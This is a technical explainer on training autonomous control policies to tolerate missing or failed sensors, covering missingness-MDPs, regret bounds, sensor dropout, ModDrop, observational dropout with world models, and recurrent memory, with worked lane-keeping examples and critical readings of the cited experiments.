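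Wendland and colleagues stress that missingness is not ignorable when the controller plans ahead, because a plan must account for which observations are likely to arrive later. The lane-change example shows this if the car can wait one more second before deciding. Moving now is worth 0.4 points. If the controller waits and the next reading arrives, there is an 83% chance that it will show a clear lane. If the reading does not arrive, the best choice is to stay. Waiting is therefore worth 0.83 × (1 − m) points, where m is the chance that the reading is missing. If readings go missing 30% of the time, waiting is worth 0.58 points, so the controller should wait. If they go missing 60% of the time, waiting is worth only 0.33 points, so the controller should move at once, even though its belief is the same in both cases.

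When training hides sensor readings at random, the policy learns when to wait and when to act from how often they disappear. If readings disappear at a different rate on the road, or for a reason connected with danger, the policy will have learned the wrong trade-off between waiting and acting.

### Learning the missingness function

Engineers rarely know the missingness function in advance. For POMDPs in general, no amount of recorded observations and actions is enough to work out the observation function reliably. Wendland and colleagues prove that, for some kinds of missingness, the missingness function can be estimated from such recordings. Their algorithms estimate the probability of each pattern of missing features by counting how often it occurs, grouped by whatever the missingness may depend on. They then insert these probabilities into the model and pass it to an existing POMDP solver.

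The guarantee is that, for any chosen margin and any chosen level of confidence short of certainty, a finite amount of data is enough to find a policy within that margin of the best one. It depends on several assumptions:

- The number of states is finite, and the engineer already knows the probabilities with which actions lead from one state to another.
- The recordings come from a policy that has some chance of visiting every reachable state.
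- The engineer knows a lower limit for the smallest probability in the missingness function.
- The missingness depends only on features that always arrive. Alternatively, features must go missing independently of each other, no feature may affect its own chance of going missing, and every feature must have some chance of being observed in every state.

Vehicles can easily violate the last of these. A blocked Pitot probe corrupts speed, altitude and several other readings together, and if a distance sensor fails at close range, the chance of a missing reading depends on the distance being measured. According to the paper, the guarantee also requires a very large amount of data in practice.

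The method was tested on two small simulated problems. In one, a doctor treats an infection without always seeing the patient's heart rate or the severity of the infection (800 reachable states). In the other, a predator chases prey across a grid and sometimes loses sight of it (626 states in the main version). Each policy's score was scaled so that the best policy for the true missingness function scores 1, and the policy computed by assuming that each feature goes missing half the time scores 0. With suitable assumptions and enough data, the new method's policies approached 1. When the prey disappeared completely at random, 100 observations were enough to learn the missingness function exactly.

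The comparison included two general-purpose methods. PPO (proximal policy optimisation), a widely used reinforcement learning algorithm, was trained for a million steps per run, both without memory and with the last 148 observations and actions as input. Its settings were tuned with 20 searches on each problem. POMCP, a planner that simulates possible futures before each action, ran 1,000 simulations per decision and was given the correct belief when its own broke down because of an observation it had not foreseen. Both methods did significantly worse than the new one on both problems. Both had found the best policy when nothing was missing, so the missing features caused their worse results.

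This result suggests that having a memory may not be enough for a standard algorithm to cope with sensor loss. It is weaker evidence against training on hidden readings in general, because the new method was given the exact rules of each simulated world, while PPO had to learn them by trial and error. A million steps is also fairly few for PPO with such a long input, and a different kind of memory might have done better.

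The new method also failed in one version of the chase, where the prey could hide in the jungle, so its position affected whether the predator could see it. None of the algorithms' assumptions held, and their policies scored about 0 no matter how much data the algorithms had. A version of the medical problem also broke the assumptions, but the policy there still came close to the best one. Wrong assumptions about missing data can do little harm or ruin a policy, and it is hard to know which in advance.

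### Learning how the world works from incomplete data

A controller trained by reinforcement learning usually also has to learn the effects of its actions. *Efficient Reinforcement Learning with Impaired Observability* (Chen, Meng and colleagues, 2023) studies how much more experience this takes when observations go missing. In its model, the whole state and the reward arrive at each step with probability at least λ, independently of everything else, and the controller always knows when they are missing.

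If a controller treats the last observed state and all the actions since as one large state, five actions and a gap of ten steps produce almost ten million cases for every observed state. Learning about each separately would take far too long. Chen and colleagues avoid this by having the controller learn what each action does in each state over a single step. It can then calculate what a sequence of actions does.

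They measure the cost of learning as regret, the total reward lost during training compared with the best policy that faces the same missing observations. With S states, A actions, and K episodes of H steps each, the regret grows no faster than

c(λ) × √(H³ S² A K),

leaving out constants, logarithms and a smaller term. The average loss per episode therefore shrinks in proportion to 1/√K, so four times as many episodes halve it. This is the same rate as with complete observations. Missing data enters through c(λ), which is 1 when 90% of observations arrive, 4 when half do and 100 when only a tenth do. It rises so steeply because the controller needs two observations in a row to see what an action did, and the chance of that is λ².

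The formula also contains S² where the best result for complete observations has S, which makes the bound ten times larger for a system with 100 states. Chen and colleagues remove this difference when training is very long and the arrival rate is above 1 − 1/A, or 80% with five actions. They suspect that how a controller should learn really changes at this rate, but have not proved it.

Ryabchenko and Mou obtained a comparable result when the controller's actions affect the chance of an observation, as when a car slows down in fog and its camera can see the road again. They assume that the transition probabilities and rewards are linear functions of known features, which allows for very large numbers of states. The controller's regret also grows at the rate known for complete observations.

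These results are encouraging because they show that random gaps in the data need not make learning hopeless. But they concern the amount of experience needed, not computing time. In Chen and colleagues' method, the computation needed for planning can still grow exponentially with the number of steps. The proofs also cover only specific algorithms, and no comparable guarantee exists for the neural networks that drive cars in experiments.

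Like the Kalman filter results and the missingness-MDP, they also assume that the controller knows which readings are missing. This assumption fails when a sensor gives false readings without any sign of a fault. For example, a belief update would have used the 737 MAX's false angle of attack as a genuine reading and assigned a high probability to the wrong state.

### What training cannot recover

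Regret is measured against the best policy that has the same gaps in its data, so regret per episode can fall to zero while the car still drives much worse than it would with working sensors. Chen and colleagues examined this remaining loss separately, for observations that arrive late rather than never. Part of the loss comes from choosing a single action for the whole belief instead of the best action for each state. In the lane-change example, this part is 0.5 points, the difference between 0.9 and 0.4.

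The loss disappears if the system is fully predictable, because the controller can then calculate the current state from the last one it observed. The loss grows as the system becomes more random. In a simulation with 20 states and episodes of ten steps, the longest constant delay reduced the best policy's reward by 0.21 points per episode when actions nearly always had their intended effect, and by 0.33 when they failed a fifth of the time.

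The loss can also appear suddenly as the delay grows. Chen and colleagues built a two-state system in which the right action at one step depends on the initial state. The delay causes no loss if the observation of that state arrives just in time, but if it arrives one step later, every policy must act without it and is wrong half the time.

Extra information cannot hurt a controller that uses it well. *Intermittent Kalman Filtering* (2013) explains why this holds for estimation, where an estimator that receives more readings can always discard some and do as well as one that receives fewer. A trained policy may fall short of this ideal, as the robot arms with blank depth images did. Training with some readings hidden can in principle correct this shortfall by teaching the policy to rely on a second sensor that measures the same thing, or to remember the last good reading and allow for its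 age.

A controller cannot learn to tell two situations apart if all its readings and actions so far are the same in both, even if it remembers them perfectly. If a lorry ahead starts to brake just after the last camera frame arrives, and no other sensor measures the distance to it, the controller has the same data as if the lorry had kept its speed. A well-trained policy might slow down during every such gap as a precaution, which would delay the car unnecessarily when the road is clear, but it cannot brake only when the lorry does.

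## How does dropping whole sensors during training work?

When two sensors always agree, ordinary training does not reward a policy for using both. Sensor dropout does, by repeatedly removing sensors during training. Guan-Horng Liu and four colleagues at Carnegie Mellon University adapted the idea to reinforcement learning and named it in their 2017 paper, *Learning End-to-end Multimodal Sensor Policies for Autonomous Navigation*. Other researchers had already hidden whole inputs to train networks that recognise gestures.

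### Switching off a sensor inside the network

The policy first processes each sensor's readings separately. Each sensor has its own feature extractor, a small network that turns raw readings into a list of numbers called features. In the racing experiment described below, camera images passed through three convolutional layers, which detect local patterns such as edges, and laser scans passed through two. Speed and similar readings went through unchanged. The network then joins all the features into one list, and shared layers use it to calculate the steering and acceleration.

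Sensor dropout acts on the joined list of features, just before the shared layers. An on/off vector contains a 1 for each sensor that stays on and a 0 for each one that training hides, so (1, 1, 0) hides the third of three sensors. The network multiplies each feature by its sensor's entry, which sets all the third sensor's features to zero. This blocks the sensor completely, whereas setting an image's pixels to zero would not, because the extractor's layers add constants and would still produce some non-zero features.

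Ordinary dropout would zero each feature independently. If a camera supplies 60 features and each has a 50% chance of being zeroed, about 30 remain each time, which is probably enough to show where the road goes. The chance of zeroing all 60 at once is about one in a billion billion, so the policy never trains without the camera.

### Which sensors to hide, and how often

M sensors have 2ᴹ possible on/off combinations. Liu and colleagues exclude the one with every sensor off, which leaves 2ᴹ − 1, or seven for three sensors. Ordinary dropout doesn't need this rule because it acts on hundreds of units, which are almost never all dropped at once. But if three sensors each had an even chance of being dropped, all three would be missing one time in eight, and the policy would have no sensor data to act on.

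In the experiment, the seven combinations initially had equal probability. Each sensor was therefore on in four draws out of seven, and all three were on in only one draw out of seven. These probabilities affect what the policy becomes good at, since training in effect maximises a weighted average,

p₁J₁ + p₂J₂ + … + p₇J₇,

where Jⱼ is the return with combination j and pⱼ is the probability of drawing it. The policy's behaviour under one combination is called a sub-policy. All seven sub-policies share the same weights, so a change that improves one can make another worse, and driving with every sensor working counts for only a seventh of the total. An engineer could give the complete set more weight, or favour the failures that seem most likely. Liu and colleagues mention adapting the probabilities to how reliable each sensor currently is, but leave this to future work.

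When there are many inputs, hiding each with equal probability can leave a policy poorly prepared to lose an important one. In *Admissable*, Stahlhofen, Hermes and colleagues (2026) trained simulated walking robots to cope with losing any one input for a whole episode. Their largest robot, Ant, has 105 inputs, so uniform hiding removed each less than 1% of the time. The policy still performed extremely badly when its most important input was missing. Averaging performance over all the inputs could easily have concealed this failure.

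Their remedy is to hide inputs more often when losing them does more damage. Every 5,000 steps, they test the policy without each input in turn and set the probability of hiding that input roughly in inverse proportion to the return without it. If three inputs give returns of 1,000, 3,000 and 3,000 when missing, training hides them 60%, 20% and 20% of the time. This improved the worst case on all three robots tested, most of all on Ant. A car with three sensors is less exposed to the problem, because uniform sampling hides each sensor 43% of the time.

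*Learning Contrastive Multimodal Fusion with Improved Modality Dropout for Disease Detection* (2025) trains a medical network on every combination of inputs at once instead of sampling them. This is practical because the network has few types of input and the part that combines them is small. Ten sensors would require calculating 1,023 combinations at every update.

### Rescaling the remaining features

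Hiding a sensor also changes the size of the signal that reaches the shared layers. Each unit there multiplies the features by its weights and adds up the results. Suppose three sensors supply 10, 30 and 60 features, every feature has the value 0.5 and every weight is 0.02. With all the sensors on, the sum is 100 × 0.5 × 0.02 = 1. Without the third sensor it is only 0.4, and the later layers receive an unusually weak signal. Sensor dropout corrects this by multiplying the remaining features by

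α = total number of features / number of features kept.

Losing the third sensor gives α = 100/40 = 2.5, which brings the sum back to 1. The factor depends heavily on which sensors remain:

| Sensors left on | Features kept | Factor α |
|---|---|---|
| All three | 100 | 1 |
| Second and third | 90 | 1.11 |
| First and third | 70 | 1.43 |
| Third only | 60 | 1.67 |
| First and second | 40 | 2.5 |
| Second only | 30 | 3.33 |
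| First only | 10 | 10 |

Ordinary dropout multiplies the surviving units by a fixed factor of 1/(1 − p), where p is the chance of dropping a unit. This works well with many units. If 1,000 units each have an even chance of surviving, the number that survive is nearly always between 450 and 550, so doubling the signal is about right. With three sensors, the share of features that survives varies too much for a fixed factor.

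Yi, Lee and colleagues (2019), in *Why Not to Use Zero Imputation?*, explain why the correction can matter. They proved that, under simplifying assumptions, the average output of a purely linear network is proportional to the share of its inputs that are present. They also found that a network trained on hospital records predicted a higher risk of death for the same patient as more test results became available, although the records showed no such trend. Dividing the inputs by the number of known values, which is nearly the same correction as α, removed this bias. It also made predictions slightly more accurate on five disease-prediction tasks, but not on the death-prediction data set.

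Rescaling multiplies every remaining feature by the same factor, whatever the feature means, which is a drawback for control. In the racing experiment, the camera accounted for 87.9% of the features, so losing it multiplies the others by about 8.3. Since the speed reading passes through its extractor unchanged, 20 metres per second reaches the shared layers as about 165. A policy can adapt to this in training, but it has to learn that the same number can mean different speeds depending on which sensors are missing.

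The lane-keeping car that splits its offset correction equally between camera and lidar shows another side of the problem. Its policy is

turn = −0.01 × camera offset − 0.01 × lidar offset − 1.2 × heading.

At 20 metres per second, this car halves its offset in about 2.6 seconds. If the camera fails and its reading becomes zero, this takes about 4.6 seconds. Rescaling multiplies the other two terms by 3/2. The lidar term then steers the car more strongly towards the centre, but the heading term also resists the turn more strongly, so the time falls only to 4.4 seconds. Doubling the lidar's coefficient and leaving the heading term alone would work best. Some versions of the method don't rescale. According to *Sequential Modality Dropout for Robust Multi-Modal Sequential Recommendation* (2026), this is the usual convention when networks drop a whole type of input.

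### Telling a zero from a missing reading

To double the lidar's coefficient only when the camera fails, the policy needs an input that shows whether the camera has failed. A zero in the camera's slot is ambiguous, because a perfectly centred car also produces a zero. Adding a mask indicator, which is 0 when the reading is present and 1 when it is missing, separates the two cases. A centred car then produces the pair (0, 0), and a failed camera produces (0, 1).

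The policy also needs a way to use the indicator. In a linear rule, the indicator can only add a constant to the output, which Lipton, Kale and Wetzel (2016) explain in *Modeling Missing Data in Clinical Time Series with RNNs* is equivalent to replacing every missing reading with the same fixed value. The lane-keeping car would steer slightly to one side whenever the camera failed, which is useless. In a network with a hidden layer, the indicator can also change how strongly the network responds to other inputs, such as the lidar. *NeuMiss networks* (2020) gives some theoretical support for combining zeros with indicators by showing that such a network is closely related to one designed for missing values.

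Lipton and colleagues measured the benefit of adding indicators on 10,401 stays in a children's intensive care unit, where networks had to infer diagnoses from 13 measurements that were often missing. The score ran from 0.5 for guessing to 1 for perfect ranking. Adding indicators to zero-filled data raised the score of a network with memory from 0.866 to 0.873, and that of a network without memory from 0.826 to 0.838. A linear model gained less, from 0.811 to 0.814. Part of these gains probably came from doctors ordering tests based on what they suspected. The indicators alone, without any measurements, gave the network with memory a score of 0.841. When training hides sensors at random, the indicators contain no such clue about the state of the world and only mark which readings to trust.

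Leaving out the indicator can cause an error that more training does not remove. *Active Feature Acquisition With Incomplete Training Data* (Rezvan, Schütz and colleagues, 2026) studies programs that choose which measurements to take before making a prediction. In one example, a shortcut gives the right answer 75% of the time. A longer route is always right if its last measurement is available, but right only half the time if it isn't. If that measurement is missing from 60% of the training cases, a learner without the indicator estimates the longer route's accuracy as 0.4 × 1 + 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.7 and chooses the shortcut. It still chooses the shortcut when every measurement is available, because it has averaged over two different situations. A driving policy that cannot tell a working sensor from a failed one may learn a similar compromise.

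A network may learn to detect missing readings without an indicator. Lipton and colleagues point out that a value of exactly zero strongly suggests a missing reading, since real measurements are rarely exactly zero. The evidence is even stronger when a whole camera goes off and dozens of features become zero together. The indicator therefore matters most for sensors that supply only one or two numbers. Another solution is to replace the zeros with a learned pattern that stands for "missing", as the disease-detection network does.

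Stahlhofen and colleagues give their policies both zeros and indicators. It is less clear whether the original version of sensor dropout does. Liu and colleagues describe the on/off vector as an additional input to the network, but in their formulas it only switches off and rescales features, and is not passed to the shared layers.

### Making the sub-policies agree

A policy trained with sensor dropout can drive under each combination of sensors and still jerk the steering wheel when the combination changes. If the complete set of sensors leads to a steering command of 0.10 and the lidar alone leads to 0.04, the command jumps at the moment the other sensors fail. Liu and colleagues add an auxiliary loss, an extra penalty during training that pulls the sub-policies towards the best one:

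L = λ × Σ (action of sub-policy j − action of the best sub-policy)².

The sum runs over a batch of recorded situations, and λ sets the penalty's weight relative to the main goal of raising the return. The algorithm finds the best sub-policy using a critic, a second network that estimates the return that follows an action. For each sub-policy, the algorithm calculates the actions it would take in the recorded situations and adds up the critic's estimates for them. It then selects the sub-policy with the highest total. In the steering example, if the sub-policy that uses the complete set scores highest, the lidar-only sub-policy receives a penalty of λ × 0.06² = 0.0036λ for that situation. The target actions come from a slowly updated copy of the policy so that they do not shift at every step.

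A sub-policy that lacks some sensors can outperform the one with every sensor. A large camera image can take longer to learn from than a few speed and position readings, so a sub-policy without the camera might perform best early in training and guide the others.

The squared penalty has a weakness that would not show up on an empty racetrack. A sub-policy that lacks the information to copy the best one exactly minimises the penalty by choosing the average of the best one's actions. Suppose the camera shows an obstacle and the best sub-policy steers left or right, depending on which side is free. A sub-policy that detects the obstacle but not the free side would minimise its penalty by driving straight on. The main training goal discourages this, so the outcome depends partly on λ.

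### ModDrop and other relatives

The closest predecessor is *ModDrop*, which Neverova, Wolf and colleagues (2015) developed for a network that recognises Italian hand gestures from video of each hand, body-joint positions and sound. During training, each of these four channels had a 10% chance of being set to zero, independently of the others. All four were therefore present about 66% of the time, compared with 14% for all three sensors in Liu and colleagues' experiment.

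On a fixed set of recordings, ModDrop helped a network recognise gestures when a channel was missing. Without the body-joint positions, a network trained with ordinary dropout recognised only 38.4% of the gestures, while one trained with ModDrop as well recognised 92.8%. Without the sound, the figures were 84.1% and 92.6%. When nothing was missing, both networks recognised 96.8%. Both had trained with ordinary dropout, so the comparison isolates the effect of hiding whole channels. In an analysis of a simpler, single-layer network, Neverova and colleagues showed that ModDrop links the weights of channels that usually rise and fall together, which pushes the network to respond to them in a similar way.

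Neverova and colleagues trained a separate network for each channel before training the combined network. Liu and colleagues argue that this suits reinforcement learning poorly, because a policy's own actions determine what data it collects. For example, a camera-only policy that drifts wide in bends learns mainly from views of the track's edge, while a laser-only policy may spend most of its time in the middle, so the two would have learned from different situations before being combined. Sensor dropout skips this stage and trains everything together from the start. DropPath, a related method for robot control, instead hides inputs only in a second stage of training. *Simple Masked Training Strategies Yield Control Policies That Are Robust* (Skand, Pandit and colleagues, 2025) later applies masked training to robots whose sensors wear out.

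### The racing experiment

Liu and colleagues tested sensor dropout in the car-racing simulator TORCS. The simulated car was alone on the track, with no other cars and no obstacles. Its policy controlled steering and acceleration, and had three types of sensor:

- **Physical state:** ten numbers, consisting of velocity in three directions, position and angle relative to the centre line, the speeds of the four wheels and the engine speed.
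- **Laser:** 19 distance readings spread over the 180 degrees in front of the car.
- **Camera:** colour images of 64 by 64 pixels.

These sensors provide much of the same information. Position, angle and speed are most of what a car needs to stay on an empty track, and the laser and camera also show where the track's edges are. This overlap makes the task a favourable test for a method that relies on one sensor replacing another.

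The paper trains policies with two algorithms. DDPG (deep deterministic policy gradient) trains one network to choose actions and a critic to evaluate them. NAF (normalised advantage function) has no separate critic. It learns the value of actions as a function with a known peak, which gives the best action directly. Using both algorithms makes the results less likely to depend on a peculiarity of one. For sensor dropout, the paper reports the best policy learned, which may perform better than the policy from a typical training run.

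The most quoted result is about noise, not missing sensors. The policies had trained with perfect readings, and the test added random errors from a bell curve (Gaussian noise) to imitate mildly imperfect sensors. Liu and colleagues compared a policy trained with sensor dropout against a system of three single-sensor policies with a selector that chose which of them should drive. Liu (2017), in *High Dimensional Planning and Learning for Off-Road Driving*, a master's thesis on the same work, gives the full scores, in units of 10,000:

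| System | Without noise | With noise | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three single-sensor policies with a selector | 1.51 ± 0.57 | 0.73 ± 0.40 | 51.7% |
| One policy trained with sensor dropout | 2.54 ± 0.08 | 2.29 ± 0.60 | 9.8% |

No sensor failed in this test. The published abstract gives the improvement "from 50% to 10%" in the same sentence as partial sensor failure, so readers can easily mistake these figures for losses after a failure. The comparison also does not isolate the effect of sensor dropout, because one system combines all three sensors for every decision and the other follows a single sensor at a time. Averaging over several noisy sensors reduces error even without sensor dropout. The thesis does report that a three-sensor NAF policy trained without sensor dropout was sensitive to noise, especially in the laser readings, but it shows this only in charts.

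### What happened when sensors went missing

Liu and colleagues also ran tests that are more relevant to sensor loss, in which they blocked some of the sensors at random. They assumed that the system had already detected the fault, so the network had the correct on/off vector and could rescale the remaining features. A policy with no protection did poorly. Ordinary dropout helped, sensor dropout helped more, and adding the auxiliary loss tended to improve results on tracks that the policies had not trained on. The paper shows these results in a bar chart without giving the numbers.

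They also tested each of the six combinations with at least one sensor missing. On the training track, the unprotected policy and the one with ordinary dropout lost most of their performance when the camera was off. The policy trained with sensor dropout kept working, even with both camera and laser off. It then still had its position and angle relative to the centre line, but no direct view of the next bend.

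Part of the contrast may come from the test itself, because Liu and colleagues apparently rescaled the remaining features for every policy, including those that had never trained with rescaling. With the camera off, those policies received features about eight times their normal size, which could disrupt the driving even if the remaining sensors were sufficient. The researchers also measured how strongly small changes in the inputs altered the policy's actions, and divided the effect of the physical state and laser together by that of the camera. On the training track, this ratio was 1.65 for NAF and 1.46 for DDPG without sensor dropout, compared with 1.28 and 1.17 with it. The policies trained without sensor dropout were therefore already more sensitive to the other sensors than to the camera, which makes the rescaling explanation more plausible. This is only a hint, because sensitivity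 to small changes does not show what happens when a sensor disappears entirely. Testing those policies without rescaling would have settled the question.

The action variances give a clearer picture. They measure how much the sub-policies' commands differ from each other in the same situations:

| Algorithm and command | No sensor dropout | Sensor dropout | Sensor dropout and auxiliary loss |
|---|---|---|---|
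| NAF, steering | 0.1177 | 0.0819 | 0.0135 |
| NAF, acceleration | 0.4559 | 0.0472 | 0.0186 |
| DDPG, steering | 0.3329 | 0.0302 | 0.0290 |
| DDPG, acceleration | 0.5714 | 0.0427 | 0.0143 |

Sensor dropout alone removed about 90% of the disagreement in three of the four cases. For steering with NAF it removed only 30%, and most of the reduction came from the auxiliary loss. For steering with DDPG, the auxiliary loss added almost nothing. Low variance is useful only if the car also drives well, since a policy that ignored its sensors would have a variance of zero.

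### The cost when every sensor works

Liu and colleagues give two different accounts of whether sensor dropout harms driving when all the sensors work. In their summary of training, they report that final performance was slightly lower with sensor dropout than without it, for both algorithms. In their discussion, they write that neither ordinary dropout nor sensor dropout caused any "apparent degradation" with all the sensors on. In the thesis, Liu repeats only the slight decrease. Both statements could be true if the training curves include driving with hidden sensors, but they do not say in the paper whether the curves do. Either way, any loss of performance on this track seems to have been small.

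Dropping whole sensors during training can greatly reduce performance when all the sensors are working. In *Targeted Modality Dropout for Real-Robot Manipulation Robust to Intermittent Vision Loss*, Shikada, Osamura and colleagues (2026) trained a two-armed robot to copy human demonstrations of six tasks, such as standing a bottle upright or closing a zip. Its inputs were camera images, motor currents and a written instruction. With all of them available, the robot succeeded in 14 of 30 attempts after ordinary training, but in only 4 of 30 after training that hid a randomly chosen type of input. Three of those four successes were on one task, pulling out a plug.

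Shikada and colleagues then hid the input the network relied on most, as judged by its attention weights, and added a term that favored spreading attention evenly across inputs. This version succeeded in 15 of 30 attempts. Because they made both changes at once, the experiment does not show that the choice of input made the difference, and five attempts per task is a small sample. The robot also learned by imitation, so the result may not carry over to reinforcement learning.

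The type of sensor probably explains part of the difference between the racing car and the robot. A laser can replace a camera on an empty track, but motor currents cannot show where a bottle is lying. When the robot's cameras are hidden, the network has to produce the right movement without the information it needs, and what it learns from those examples may interfere with how it acts when the cameras are available. The amount of hiding also matters, but not in a simple way. At its peak, Shikada and colleagues' training hid some of the input in 60% of examples, more than ModDrop's 34% but less than the 86% in the racing experiment.

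### What "guarantees" means here

Liu and colleagues write several times that sensor dropout "guarantees" that the policy will function when some of its sensors fail, but they do not prove this. Their claim rests on simulations, in which the policies they tested continued to earn reward when a fault had been detected and at least one sensor still worked. Chen and colleagues' regret bound and the result on missingness-MDPs are mathematical guarantees, because each states its assumptions and proves a limit on the loss.

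A proof would at least need to assume something about what the remaining sensors measure because, for example, the physical state alone doesn't include another car's position on the track.

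## How does hiding observations for stretches of time work?

Observational dropout hides the whole observation at once, unlike sensor dropout, which always leaves at least one sensor on. Freeman and colleagues fill the gaps with predictions, while later methods mostly give the controller a memory.

### Replacing the observation with a prediction

Freeman and colleagues train two neural networks together, a policy and a world model. The world model outputs a complete observation in the same format as a real one. At each step, the policy receives the real observation with probability p, the peek probability, and the world model's output the rest of the time. (The formula in the paper has its inequality the wrong way round, which would make p the chance of not seeing the real observation. The paper's text and results use p as described here.)

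When several steps in a row are hidden, the world model has to work from its own previous output, so its errors can accumulate. The next real observation replaces the prediction and removes the error. For example, suppose the lane-keeping car drifts 2 cm to the left at every step, but the world model has learned a drift of only 1.5 cm. Leaving out the effect of steering, the policy would receive these offsets:

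| Step | True offset | Source of the policy's input | Offset the policy receives |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 cm | Real observation | 10 cm |
| 2 | 12 cm | World model | 11.5 cm |
| 3 | 14 cm | World model | 13 cm |
| 4 | 16 cm | World model | 14.5 cm |
| 5 | 18 cm | Real observation | 18 cm |

The policy gets no mask indicator. At step 4 it receives 14.5 cm, and nothing in its input shows that this value is a prediction or that the last real observation is three steps old.

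Engineers usually train a world model by comparing its predictions with what actually happened. Observational dropout leaves out this comparison. Training adjusts both networks only to increase the reward, which always comes from the real environment. It uses a population-based version of the REINFORCE algorithm, which tests many slightly different sets of weights and moves towards those that earned more reward. If predicting an offset of 14.5 cm instead of 16 cm makes the car steer too weakly and lose reward, training will tend to favor weights that predict better. A prediction error that does not reduce the reward can persist indefinitely.

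One advantage of this set-up is that the world model practises predicting from its own output. A model trained only to predict from real observations may do badly when it has to continue from its own imperfect predictions. Alrasheed, Azam and Akhtar (2026), in *The Planning Limits of Latent World Models*, measured the effect of such practice on world models for robot arms, which they trained to predict in the usual way. With one image encoder and a planner that looked five steps ahead, practising on runs of five predictions instead of one raised the number of steps over which the model could reliably pick out good actions from five to ten. Runs of up to twenty predictions brought no further gain, and with another encoder the practice did not help.

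### Why an inaccurate world model can be good enough

Freeman and colleagues argue that world models evolved in animal brains because they aided survival, not because anything trained them to predict. In their first example, the model can be almost entirely wrong. A few coefficients describe how a pole balanced on a cart moves when it tilts only slightly. If these coefficients are picked at random, a control rule that balances the resulting imaginary pole will often balance the real one too. This works because a rule that pushes back firmly against both the pole's tilt and its speed of tilting can balance many different poles.

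The main experiment uses a harder task, in which the controller must swing the pole up by moving the cart and then balance it. The controller still solved this task when it saw only 10% of the frames, and solved it about half the time with 5%. The simulated pole is fully predictable, though, and missing data need not worsen control in such a system, as Chen and colleagues showed for delayed observations.

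To find out what the world models had learned, Freeman and colleagues trained new policies entirely inside them and then tested those policies on the original task. The best world models came from peek probabilities of about 3 to 5%. Policies trained in them could swing the pole up in the original task but balanced it only briefly. In one world model, the pole came to rest at a slant. Their explanation is that the original policy depended on prediction much more to swing the pole up than to balance it. Near the upright position, an occasional real observation was enough to correct the balance, so accurate predictions there earned little extra reward. At higher peek probabilities, the policy could manage without the world model, which then learned little.

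In the published reviews from NeurIPS (2019), the machine-learning conference that accepted the paper, one reviewer objected that the original version did not compare the method with a world model trained explicitly to predict. The final version includes this comparison. At the same size, the world models from observational dropout could produce better policies for the real pole, but the advantage disappeared when the explicitly trained model was ten times wider. After seeing these results, the reviewer still considered it an open question whether there was any reason to learn a world model with observational dropout.

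### The grid world

The next task takes place on a grid of 12 by 12 squares with 30 apples, which add to the agent's reward, and 30 fires, which reduce it. The agent sees the 5 by 5 block of squares around it. The world model can predict most of the next view by shifting the current one. If the agent steps to the right, everything in view moves one column to the left, and a new column appears that the world model cannot reliably predict.

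Freeman and colleagues compared two world models. A fully connected network with 10,650 weights treats every square separately, while a convolutional network with 1,201 weights applies the same small calculation to each square. The convolutional network consistently led to better scores, although the larger network could have represented a more accurate model. An apple shifts in the same way wherever it is, so the convolutional network has to learn the shift only once. Still, a typical convolutional model learned reliable predictions only for moving down and to the right. This was enough because an agent can collect apples without moving in every direction.

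The outputs of the fully connected models had no recognisable relation to the agent's next view, yet the policies did almost as well with them. The two networks had apparently learned to use outputs that carried useful information without looking like observations. The same NeurIPS reviewer had pointed out this possibility. If the policy can distinguish real observations from generated ones, the world model doesn't need to predict anything, and the two networks together are simply a recurrent network, which has a memory. Freeman and colleagues accept the point in the paper, and they kept most of their policies small to discourage this behaviour.

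### Car Racing

In the game Car Racing, a car has to cover as much of a randomly generated track as possible in a short time. A separate network compresses each image of the track into 16 numbers. The policy and the world model both use these numbers, and each has one hidden layer of only ten units.

The car could still get round the track with 70% of the frames hidden. To see what the policy had been responding to, Freeman and colleagues turned the world model's predictions back into images. At a peek probability of 10%, the images showed plausible small movements of the car relative to the road and some of the upcoming turns. But during one long gap, the world model predicted a turn that was not there, and the error lasted until the next real observation. The models also tended to leave out the car's forward motion unless a real or falsely predicted turn was in view.

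This task differs from the pole task because the track ahead is new information. Once the car has driven past the last stretch of road it saw, even a perfect predictor can only guess which way the road turns. Freeman and colleagues warn that a very low peek probability leaves the agent almost disconnected from reality, especially in environments that are not fully predictable.

The amount of hiding that produced the best world model varied widely between tasks. The best peek probability was 3 to 5% for the pole and about 50% in the grid world. In Car Racing, a simple linear policy using only the world model's internal features drove best when the world model had been trained with a peek probability of around 40%. For the pole and the racing car, the best value was close to the point where the original policy's performance began to fall. An engineer would therefore have to find a suitable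 value for each vehicle by experiment.

### What this means for faulty sensors

These experiments give some support to the conjecture in *Seeing the World Blindfolded* that observational dropout could make high-stakes controllers more robust. A policy and a world model can keep a simulated car on the track with most of the frames missing, and a single good frame is enough to correct the predictions. But Freeman and colleagues do not report how an ordinarily trained policy copes when frames go missing. Their results therefore show that a controller can learn these tasks despite the gaps, but not how much protection the training provides. Another NeurIPS reviewer also found it hard to tell whether the idea would apply outside simulation.

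During training, the program that hides the observation also switches the policy over to the world model. A real vehicle would need a fault detector to make that switch, and a silent fault might never trigger the switch.

Hiding the source of each observation from the policy suits the original purpose, because it pushes the world model to produce realistic predictions, but it is a serious drawback for safety. The policy is not told how long it has gone without a real observation, which a careful driver would use to decide when to slow down. In the earlier lane-change example, the best choice was to change lane after one missing reading but stay put after two. If the world model outputs "clear" both times, the policy receives the same input and changes lane both times. The world model could in principle learn to indicate uncertainty through unusual output values, but this would be another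 private code, and nothing in the method specifically encourages it. In Car Racing, the policy likewise had no basis for treating the false turn differently from a real one.

### Giving the policy a memory

The usual alternative to a predicted observation is a recurrent network. At each step, it combines the new observation with a list of numbers called the hidden state, which it carries over from the previous step:

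new hidden state = F(old hidden state, observation, last action).

The policy chooses its action from the hidden state. If the observation is missing, the hidden state still holds information from earlier ones, and F can update it for the time that has passed. The hidden state therefore serves as a belief, although it need not be a proper probability distribution. Two common designs are the LSTM (long short-term memory) and the simpler GRU (gated recurrent unit). Both have gates that learn how much of the old state to keep at each step.

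Hausknecht and Stone (2015), in *Deep Recurrent Q-Learning for Partially Observable MDPs*, blanked out each frame of the video game Pong with a probability of one half. Their network received one frame at a time, which does not show the ball's speed or direction, so its LSTM had to infer these from earlier frames. It played well, but a network without recurrence could also play well when it received the last ten frames together. In another test, they trained both kinds of network on nine games with every frame visible and blanked out frames only afterwards. Both performed much worse, but the recurrent network's performance fell less. Memory can therefore give some protection even if no frames were missing in training.

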